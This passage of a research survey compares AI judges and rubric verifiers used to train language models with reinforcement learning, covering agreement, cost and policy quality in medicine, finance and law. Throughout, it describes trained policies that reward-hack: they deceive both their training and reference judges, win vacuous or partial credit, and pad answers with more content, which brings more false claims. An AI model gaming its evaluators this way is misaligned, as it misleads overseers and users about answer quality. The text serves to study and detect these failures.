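The table includes three further tests of where the reasoning judges' advantage comes from. In one, the team skipped the imitation stage and trained 4B and 8B judges with GRPO alone, so the judges learned to reason towards the right score without seeing the reference judge's reasoning. Agreement fell by only 0.8 points for the 4B judge and 3.4 for the 8B, but the policies trained with these judges showed the same reward hacking as those trained with judges that don't reason. Learning from the reference judge's reasoning therefore affected the trained policies much more than it affected agreement.

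In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the 14B non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge. This is close to the best method in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a single score based on a whole rubric. The rubric raised the untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but it raised the trained judge's by only 1.9 points, and the policies still exploited the trained judge. A rubric therefore doesn't necessarily protect against reward hacking. The test is weaker evidence about verifiers that give a separate verdict on each criterion, which Liu and colleagues did not try.

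In the last test, the team had gpt-oss-120b produce short, medium and long reasoning, and trained an 8B judge on each kind. The judges wrote an average of 43 (short), 200 (medium) and 982 (long) tokens before giving a score. Longer reasoning raised both agreement and the policies' reference scores. From medium to long, agreement rose by 3.4 points while the number of tokens rose about fivefold, so a developer who looked only at agreement might reasonably have chosen the medium judge.

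The team also ran a smaller experiment with 8B judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The judges chose the same answer as the reference judge 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Again, only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept a high reference score. A group of eight answers required 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and training took about six times as long.

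### When the reference judge is wrong too

These results are weaker evidence than they appear for reasoning judges that have learned from a strong model's reasoning. When the researchers read the answers of a policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to write answers that deceived both its own judge and the reference judge, and had not become more helpful. All 100 answers they inspected used the same approach. Adding a warning about it to the reference judge's instructions didn't stop it from working. Some of these policies also did very well on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

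In the table, a falling reference score therefore shows that the policy found a weakness in the training judge that the reference judge doesn't have. A rising score can mean that the policy improved or that it found a weakness both judges share. A judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning probably also picks up its weaknesses, which would explain why imitation mattered so much. The experiment still shows that agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't predict how a judge will affect training, but it doesn't show that reasoning judges train better policies.

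The same doubt applies to any study in which a model scores the trained policy, including many of the rubric experiments. It is greatest when the training judge learned from the reference judge or when training is long. In this case, the reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so a shorter run might have missed the problem. Using a judge from another developer offers limited protection, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and still scored the answers too highly. Tests that a program can check are safer, as is having people read a sample of the policy's answers, especially after a sudden jump in the score.

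## Choosing among rubric verifiers in medicine, finance and law

Studies of reward models and overall scores don't establish how well agreement predicts the quality of the trained model when the verifier checks a rubric criterion by criterion. The most direct test so far is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Northcutt, Guzmán and Athalye of Handshake AI and ETH Zurich. They trained the same policies in the same way with up to 12 different verifiers. Training with the least accurate verifier produced much worse policies than training with most of the others. Among the rest, agreement with stronger judges only roughly predicted policy quality, and one verifier that cost 45 cents per thousand answers produced policies about as good as any.

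### From 52 candidates to 12 verifiers

The team first had 52 models grade Qwen3 8B's answers to tasks from HealthBench's hard subset. Each model graded three criteria per call with little reasoning, as it would in training, and the team compared its verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%, with many candidates between 78% and 87%. The 95.5% came from Opus itself, grading three criteria per call with little reasoning like the other candidates. One candidate failed on 99.1% of criteria and returned a single verdict, which implies that the screening set had only about 110 criteria. With that many criteria, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of at least 7 points.

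Twelve of the candidates supplied training rewards. Of these, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, agreed most with Opus, at 90.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached 91.8%, but neither it nor Opus was used to train a policy. The experiment therefore compares poor verifiers with good ones but doesn't include the most accurate.

For these 12, the team measured agreement again with all three reference judges and averaged the results. It used 20 hard HealthBench tasks for one set of figures and 20 hard and 20 ordinary tasks for another. It then trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench for about 100 steps, and the 8B policy on PRBench's finance and law tasks for about 50. The same three judges scored the trained policies on 140 separate tasks in medicine, 53 in finance and 55 in law.

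### Hard medical tasks

The table lists the verifiers by F1, with the scores of the policies they trained on 100 hard medical tasks. A dash means no run was completed.

| Training verifier | F1 | J (approximate) | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
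| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | – | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.27 | – | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
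| None (untrained policy) | | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The paper doesn't list J, but it can be calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall. For Gemma 4 31B, these are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.87, which imply that about 43% of the criteria are truly met and that the verifier wrongly passes about 17% of the others. J is therefore 0.87 − 0.17 = 0.70.

The 8B policies trained with the two Gemma verifiers tied for best, although the verifiers' F1 scores differ by 7 points. GPT-OSS-20B had a higher F1 than the smaller Gemma, but the policy trained with it scored 6 points lower. That policy was about as good as the one trained with Qwen3 Next 80B, whose F1 was 13 points below GPT-OSS-20B's.

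The paper gives no overall rank correlation for this table, so the values here are calculated from its rounded figures. Over all 12 verifiers, the rank correlation between F1 and the 8B policy's score is 0.55. It rises to 0.71 without the collapsed Qwen3 8B run, then falls to 0.61 if LFM2, the weakest verifier, is also left out. These values are very uncertain because there are so few verifiers, and the 95% interval around 0.55 runs from about zero to 0.85.

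The relationship is also weaker on the mixed test, which adds 40 ordinary tasks. For the same 8B policies, the correlation is 0.31 over all 12 verifiers and 0.15 without Qwen3 8B and LFM2. The best policy scored 0.46 and was trained with Grok 4.20 as the verifier, which has one of the lower F1 scores. GPT-OSS-20B has the second-highest F1, but its policy scored only 0.37. Grok and Mistral Small 4 each have the same agreement figures on the hard and mixed samples, so those figures probably come from the hard tasks alone, which makes this comparison a little less reliable.

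### The verifier that should have worked

As verifiers, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B have almost the same F1 and J, but the 8B policies trained with them scored 0.08 and 0.29 respectively. If both verifiers made only random errors, Rad and colleagues' equation would predict similar progress with either. Instead, the policy trained with Qwen3 8B fell to half its starting score.

Self-grading can't be the whole cause of Qwen3 8B's failure as a verifier. It was grading its own answers when it trained the 8B policy, but the 4B and 1.7B policies also fell below their starting scores with it. In the screening, Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, more than any of the other 11 models. Missing verdicts could distort the rewards, but the team didn't test this and describes the cause as unresolved. In the team's training logs, answers got longer slowly or hardly at all with this verifier,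 unlike those in the other runs the team examined.

A developer who chose verifiers by agreement alone would have had no warning of the problem, but a short trial run could have revealed it before the full run used up its budget.

### Smaller policies have less room for error

LFM2's verdicts carry very little information, but the 8B policy trained with it still improved from 0.16 to 0.21 on hard tasks. The 4B policy's score fell slightly, and the 1.7B policy collapsed, with its average answer shrinking from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Replacing Gemma 4 31B with Qwen3 Next 80B as the verifier, a less extreme change, lowered scores by 5 points for the 8B policy, 9 for the 4B and 7 for the 1.7B.

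The improvement with LFM2 also suggests that some of the gain in other runs didn't depend on accurate grading. An untrained policy may score poorly partly because its answers are too short to cover the rubric, and rewards only slightly better than chance could correct that. A control run with random verdicts would measure this part of the gain, much as a format-only reward does in mathematics, but none of the 12 verifiers provides exactly that control.

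The published scores also contain a less welcome result. The mixed test gives each of its 40 ordinary tasks four times the weight of a hard one, so the average score on ordinary tasks can be worked out from the other two:

ordinary score = (260 × mixed score − 100 × hard score) ÷ 160

| Policy | Untrained | Trained with Gemma 4 31B | Trained with Gemma 4 26B | Trained with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
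| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Rounding could change these values by about 0.01. The two smaller policies got worse on ordinary tasks with every verifier tested, including the three in the table. Forty tasks is a small sample, and it is odd that the untrained 4B policy beats the untrained 8B one. But a decline with every verifier probably comes from something the runs have in common, such as the learning rate or the lack of an effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a better verifier wouldn't necessarily fix it.

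### Finance and law

The choice of verifier made less difference in finance and law. The table gives results for the 8B policy on the mixed tests, with J calculated as before.

| Training verifier | Finance: F1 | Finance: J | Finance: policy | Law: F1 | Law: J | Law: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
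| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.34 | – | – | – |
| None (untrained policy) | | | 0.23 | | | 0.30 |

Apart from LFM2 and GPT-OSS-120B, the finance verifiers differ by up to 14 points in F1, but the scores of the policies trained with them differ by only one point. In law, the verifiers differ by up to 12 points in F1 and the policy scores by up to 3 points.

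Part of the explanation is that F1 exaggerates the differences between these verifiers. F1 depends on the share of criteria that the answers meet, which was about 43% in the hard medical sample and about 23% in finance. Qwen3 Next 80B has an F1 of about 0.65 in both fields, but its J is 0.33 in medicine and 0.63 in finance. Without LFM2, J ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 in finance and from 0.32 to 0.70 on the hard medical tasks. The verifiers were therefore more alike in finance, where even the weaker ones preserved more than half of the signal.

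Other differences between the experiments could also narrow the gaps between scores. The finance and law runs lasted half as many steps as the medical runs, and the same difference in points looks smaller on PRBench's normalised scale than on HealthBench's.

GPT-OSS-120B is the clearest exception. In finance, its F1 and J are close to those of Gemma 4 26B, but the policy it trained scored 7 points lower. In law, it trained the worst of the seven policies. Its policies also fell short on the hard subsets of both fields. A repeated shortfall is harder to attribute to chance than a single one, though each field had only one run with this verifier. Its policies in medicine were unremarkable, so a developer couldn't have predicted the problem from those results either.

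Answer length may help explain GPT-OSS-120B's poor results as a verifier. The training software limited each answer to 5,000 tokens, and in the finance run with this verifier, the share of answers that reached the limit rose from 9% to 96%. An answer that is cut off can't earn credit for the points it would have made later. But long answers were also common in the other finance and law runs, and nobody has tested whether the limit caused the poor results.

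### How much accuracy explains

To combine the medical, financial and legal results, Plesner and colleagues fitted a linear model of policy scores that accounts for the policy, the field, the difficulty of the test and the reference judge. They then added either the identity of the training verifier or only its accuracy, and recorded the increase in the share of variation that the model explained. The increase from adding identity shows roughly how much of the variation is associated with the choice of verifier, and the increase from adding accuracy shows how much of that share accuracy alone captures.

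| Information added | All policies, without the Qwen3 8B verifier | 8B policy only, with the Qwen3 8B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the verifier | 25.5% | 43.4% |
| Best single measure | 16.5% (accuracy) | 4.3% |
| F1 | 11.9% | 3.0% |

In the first set of results, accuracy accounts for about 65% (16.5 ÷ 25.5) of the variation associated with which verifier is used. In the second, the best measure accounts for only about 10%. The leading measures there, the verifier's pass rate, balanced accuracy and false-positive rate, accounted for almost equal shares.

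The two sets of results differ in two ways. The second set includes the failed Qwen3 8B runs on the 8B policy, which produced very low scores despite respectable agreement, so no measure of agreement could account for them. The first set includes the smaller policies, where LFM2 did the most harm, and LFM2's very low accuracy makes accuracy look like a better predictor. The team did not report a fit for the 8B policy alone without the Qwen3 8B verifier, which would help to separate the two effects.

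The number of records also makes the fits look more precise than they are. The first fit uses 396 records and the second 252, but the results tables list only about 43 and 27 training runs, each of which appears several times because three judges scored it on overlapping sets of tasks. The fits describe these runs and don't test whether accuracy would predict the results of new ones. A verifier's consistency, meaning how often it repeated its own verdict when it graded the same criterion again, explained almost none of the variation in the results (0.2% in the first set).

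### Choosing by price

The prices differ much more than most of the policies do. The table shows the cost of grading HealthBench answers, and the last column scales that cost to the 96,000 answers in a 100-step run.

| Model | 1,000 answers | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reference judge) | $133.20 | $12,790 |
| GPT-5.5 (reference judge) | $99.70 | $9,570 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
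| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.08 | $8 |

The reference judges used about three to four times as many tokens because they graded one criterion per call and reasoned more, but most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token. Given the same instructions, Opus used only 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B. The lowest prices are the least certain. GPT-OSS-20B's price is what one provider charged, about a third of the list price, and Gemma 4 26B's is a list price because the provider didn't report a bill. A developer could instead run Gemma 4 26B on their own hardware. The team estimates that grading a full run would take about 14 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

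Plesner and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a cheap verifier. One picks the cheapest model with an accuracy of at least 0.80, usually GPT-OSS-20B. The other always uses Gemma 4 26B. The first number in each table cell is how many points the policy scored below the best policy on that test. The percentage is the policy's improvement over the untrained policy, as a share of the best policy's improvement.

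| Choice | Medicine | Finance | Law | Average saving on grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest with accuracy of 0.80 or more | 6.2 (46%) | 1.1 (95%) | 1.7 (89%) | 99.7% |
| Always Gemma 4 26B | 0.1 (99%) | 1.5 (94%) | 1.9 (87%) | 98.8% |

These results are for the 8B policy on the mixed tests, and the saving is relative to grading with the reference judges. In finance and law, the cheapest verifier did slightly better than Gemma. In medicine, it lost more than half of the available improvement. The table implies a gap of about 6 points between the two choices in medicine, but the gap in the main results is 8 points (0.45 against 0.37). Either gap is a large loss in quality for a saving of about $35 on a training run.

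Across all 18 combinations of field, difficulty and reference judge, choosing the cheapest verifier captured 82% of the available improvement, with or without the accuracy threshold. In medicine, the threshold would have ruled out Gemma 4 26B, whose accuracy was 0.79 on the hard tasks and 0.78 on the mixed ones. Samples of 20 or 40 tasks are too small to reliably distinguish a verifier with an accuracy of 0.79 from one at 0.81.

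Picking the verifier whose scores had the highest rank correlation with the reference judge's scores captured 85% of the improvement, only 3 percentage points more than picking the cheapest verifier. In finance, this rule tends to favour GPT-OSS-120B, which had the highest average correlation on the mixed tasks but produced one of the worst policies when used for training.

Choosing Gemma 4 26B scores 95%, higher than any other selection rule. But the team chose it after seeing the policies' scores and compared 20 rules on the same results, so its margin is probably inflated. A fairer check is to choose a verifier in one field and see how well it does in another. The two Gemma models tied for first place on the hard medical tasks, and in finance and law the policies trained with each scored within 2 points of the best. The choice therefore carried over reasonably well, at least between fields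 that used the same policy and training method.

### What "good enough" can mean here

The results show that a low-cost verifier can match or beat several more expensive ones. The paper's title goes further and suggests that paying for a better verifier gains nothing, but the experiment can't show this because no policy was trained with a reference judge. The score gaps compare each policy with the best policy trained, and one trained with Opus might have scored higher still. Even Grok 4.20, the most expensive verifier used in training, cost about an eighth as much as Opus in the screening.

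Random differences between runs are a more serious problem for ranking the verifiers. The team started some configurations more than once but ran no controlled repeats with different seeds. Without Qwen3 8B and LFM2, the ten remaining 8B policies have hard-task scores with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If repeating a run changed its score with a standard deviation of 2 points, about two-thirds of the variance among these policies would be chance. Even a perfect measure of verifier quality would then correlate at only about 0.6 with the results. The weak relationship between F1 and policy scores could therefore mean that agreement is a poor guide, or that the experiment was too noisy to show how good a guide it is.

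Using the same judges to measure agreement and to score the policies probably has the opposite effect, making agreement look more useful than it is. A verifier that shares the judges' preference for thorough, confident answers will agree with them more often and will also train policies that they score highly. The scores also measure what the three judges reward, which may differ from what a doctor or lawyer would value.

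Averaging over three judges at least reduces the influence of any one of them, which can be large. In *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, three models graded the same HealthBench answers from a trained policy and gave average scores of 0.74, 0.68 and 0.57. All three scored that policy higher than a rival, by 2.7 to 3.5 points. Differences between policies can be more stable than the scores, but not always. In the study by Plesner and colleagues, the cheapest verifier above the accuracy threshold fell short by 5.0 points when Claude judged the mixed tests and by about 2 when Gemini or GPT-5.5 did.

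The length limit raises doubts about the finance and law scores especially. The average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 with every verifier, and by the end of training the limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of answers. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a large part of the gain might come from writing more. Any verifier that gives credit for extra points could teach a policy to write longer answers, which would help explain why such different verifiers produced such similar policies. Scoring the policies' answers at a fixed length would test this.

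The team didn't test for reward hacking, which Mahmoud and colleagues studied directly, and 50 to 100 steps may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit a verifier's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues saw a sudden change only after 700 steps or more. A developer planning a long run therefore can't assume the verifiers would rank in the same order.

### Related evidence since September

Nobody appears to have replicated the study or published a reply to it. The survey by Gupta and Joshi covers earlier coding experiments by some of the same researchers but not this paper. The survey also describes results that look less favourable to weak verifiers, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In the medical experiment, 65% accuracy was enough to raise the 8B policy's score on hard tasks from 0.16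 to 0.29. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because a rubric spreads the reward over many verdicts. A minimum accuracy that works for one kind of task may be too high or too low for another.

Gupta and Joshi also found that, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Plesner and colleagues used only Qwen3 policies, so their study adds no evidence about other model families.

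Three of the four researchers have since helped test verifiers against human labels in finance. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected bankers' verdicts on 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks. AI agents had answered the tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and other files. Two bankers judged each criterion separately and agreed 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels.

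A cheap model can also do well on this test if it has the right tools. The team's own verifier, Gandalf, is an agent that can open the files and run code on them. Its F1 for finding unmet criteria was 0.883 with GPT-5.4-Mini, at $14 for the whole dataset, and 0.892 with GPT-5.4, at $49. An older verifier, Archipelago, converts the files to text before a model grades them. With GPT-5.4, its F1 was 0.765 and it cost $145. The design of the verifier therefore mattered more than the choice between these two models. But Gandalf's F1 fell to 0.719 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so a very cheap model can still be a poor choice.

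These comparisons avoid the problem of using models as the reference, at least for measuring accuracy. Dücker and colleagues did not train agents with the verifiers, so it is unknown whether the gap between 0.765 and 0.892 would affect an agent's work.

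## Exploited verifiers and incomplete rubrics

A policy's rubric score can rise without its answers getting better, either because the verifier makes mistakes or because the rubric is incomplete. In the warfarin example, the policy might write that painkillers can interact with other medicines, and the verifier might wrongly credit it with warning about bleeding. A more accurate verifier could fix this. But it wouldn't help if the policy gave the proper warning and then added three paragraphs about knee pain, including a wrong dose that no line of the rubric penalises, because every verdict would already be right.

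### A weak and a strong verifier over a long run

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a study of both problems in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, each using either medical or science prompts and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. All four runs used the same settings and took their rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by models. Each run made five passes through its prompts (12,519 in medicine, 19,806 in science) and sampled 16 answers per prompt on each pass.

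The table compares the two verifiers with the majority verdict of the team's panel of three frontier judges before training.

| Verifier | Field | Agreement | Wrongly marked met | Wrongly marked not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

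The last two columns show shares of all criteria. The panel's scores indicate that the untrained policy met about 30% of the rubric. If so, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 15% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science, compared with 7% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

During training, the team regularly had the panel grade the policy's answers to 300 test prompts, with the same rubrics and weights as the training verifier. They wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned to get credit for was real. Their measure, the exploitation rate, compares checkpoints 25 steps apart:

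exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the verifier credits an answer with meeting three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, none of which it credited at the previous checkpoint. All three judges reject the first, two reject the second, and none rejects the third. The exploitation rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. The second criterion doesn't count as exploited because one judge accepted it, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

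| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Much of the starting rate of wrong credits reflects ordinary grading errors. If 30% of medical criteria are truly met, GPT-4o-mini's error rates imply that 31% of its "met" verdicts are wrong before any training. A rise in the rate is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its starting level. But the rate could also rise without new exploitation, because a policy that runs out of real improvements earns fewer deserved credits. If 4 of 10 new credits are wrong at first and 4 of 6 later, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. However, GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing after the panel's score levelled off, which fixed random errors can't explain.

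Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these larger policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The team also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

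| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and then fell by 1.5 points. That is 19% of the gain up to the peak, although the paper's text gives 25%. The text also describes the policy trained with the stronger verifier as improving until the end, but its score levelled off after about step 300. Each setting had only one run, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Despite the decline, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 6 points higher than the untrained one.

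### What the verifiers wrongly credited

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 verdicts in which the training verifier credited a criterion and all three judges rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here are invented.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%)**: the criterion requires a bleeding warning and advice to see a pharmacist, and the answer gives only the warning.
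- **Content the verifier inferred (34.6%)**: the criterion requires an explanation of why paracetamol is safer, and the answer recommends it without saying why.
- **Loose matching (29.4%)**: the criterion requires a warning about bleeding, and the answer mentions side effects in general.

The most common type, at 32.9%, was a criterion with two requirements, of which the answer met only one. The verifier passed these criteria despite an instruction in the grading prompt to fail a criterion if any part was missing. A simple precaution is to split such criteria into separate lines before training.

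GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both verifiers, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. Because the proportions were so similar, a developer can look for likely weaknesses before training by writing answers that partly meet a criterion or only mention its topic.

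*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases in which an answer earns credit for a criterion without providing the required information or action. If a vague answer and a specific one both earn the credit, that criterion does not lead GRPO to favor the specific one. The vague answer can receive the larger advantage if it scores higher on other criteria.

### Noticing the problem during training

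The training verifier's score cannot show when the panel's score has peaked. In all four runs, the verifier's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, including the two in which the panel's score had peaked earlier. Developers need another signal, and the most direct is the one the researchers used, grades from a panel of outside judges at regular checkpoints. This is practical because the sample can be small. Having three judges grade 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints takes about 17,000 gradings, while the training verifier in the medical run graded about a million answers.

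Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the policy is to write those same answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

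Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, a gap of −0.3. If the gap later shrinks to −0.2, the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it. A gap that stops shrinking suggests that the policy is no longer learning to meet the rubric, regardless of how the verifier's score changes.

The comparison works only if the policy writes good answers when given the rubric, and it did. The panel scored even the untrained policy at 0.75 in medicine with the rubric in its instructions. Without the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38. The model could already do most of what the criteria required, and training had to teach it what to include without seeing the rubric.

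The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in each of the four runs. Two curves that both rise early in training will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on the panel's 100-point scale. The checkpoint chosen by the training verifier's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

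Stopping training at the right time recovers only part of the loss. The best checkpoint trained with GPT-4o-mini still scored 2.6 points lower on HealthBench than the best one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The gap also can't show what a rubric omits, because it is measured against an answer written to satisfy that rubric.

Answer length is the easiest signal to measure. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. In science, they became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. Length grew in all four runs, so a developer who watched only length could not have told which verifier the policy was exploiting. The growth with the strong verifier was still a warning, but it pointed to an incomplete rubric rather than an exploited verifier.

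Automated auditing is another option. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both a test bed that plants known biases in a verifier and a system that searches training answers for signs of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs. Planted biases are probably easier to recognise than the mixture of errors in an ordinary verifier.

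### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical policy with the final one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The same three frontier models judged answers to 500 prompts with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. In a table that excludes ties, the paper gives these figures as 86% and 82%.

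The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The most likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest gain, 34.9 points, was on criteria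 for safety disclaimers, which a policy can meet by adding a stock sentence.

Such a rubric rewards padding. Suppose 90 of its 100 points are for content and 10 are for having no false statements. Each extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting another criterion worth 5 points and a 5% chance of being false. On average, ten extra sentences gain 5 points and lose 4, while the next ten gain another 5 but lose only 2.4. An answer can lose the accuracy points only once, so the net gain from padding grows as the answer gets longer.

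The medical policy's answers followed this pattern, growing from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more false claims (0.20), but meeting more criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. This suggests that the answers contained more mistakes because they made more claims, not because each claim had become less reliable.

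The judges' preference for the untrained policy calls for caution, partly because their instructions may have encouraged it. The prompt told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness as one of five qualities before giving an overall score. A judge with different instructions might penalize the extra length less. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, but no doctor checked it.

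The other is that nobody retrained the policy on a more balanced rubric, so the link between the rubrics' weights and the worse answers remains a correlation. The HealthBench results don't settle whether the link is causal. On HealthBench prompts, the policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, which the researchers connect with HealthBench's better balance (22.5% of its weight checks for errors or unwanted content). But the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't have shaped its answers. A simpler explanation is that its answers to those prompts grew only 1.7 times as long.

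Verifier accuracy mattered even by this measure. Judges working without a rubric rated the medical policy 2.26 points lower overall after training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and 0.95 points lower after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Ratings in both fields fell less than half as much with the stronger verifier, but the untrained science policy still won most of the comparisons.

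### Writing rubrics that separate the best answers

If the rubric is the problem, the obvious remedy is to improve it before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric most needs to be right about the best answers. Their argument starts from the policy that training with a KL penalty would eventually reach:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

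Here β is the strength of the penalty. With rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.1, the top tenth of answers would make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the bottom half less than 1%. Mistakes about bad answers hardly matter because the policy rarely produces them.

Mistakes in ranking the best answers matter more as the penalty weakens. At a β of 0.01, a correct reward brings the average true quality to 0.99. A reward that reverses the order of the top half of answers lowers the average to 0.51, while one that reverses the bottom half leaves it at 0.99. However, the theory assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal rewards, so it leaves out some errors a policy can exploit, such as when a verifier favours a certain style or accepts vague wording.

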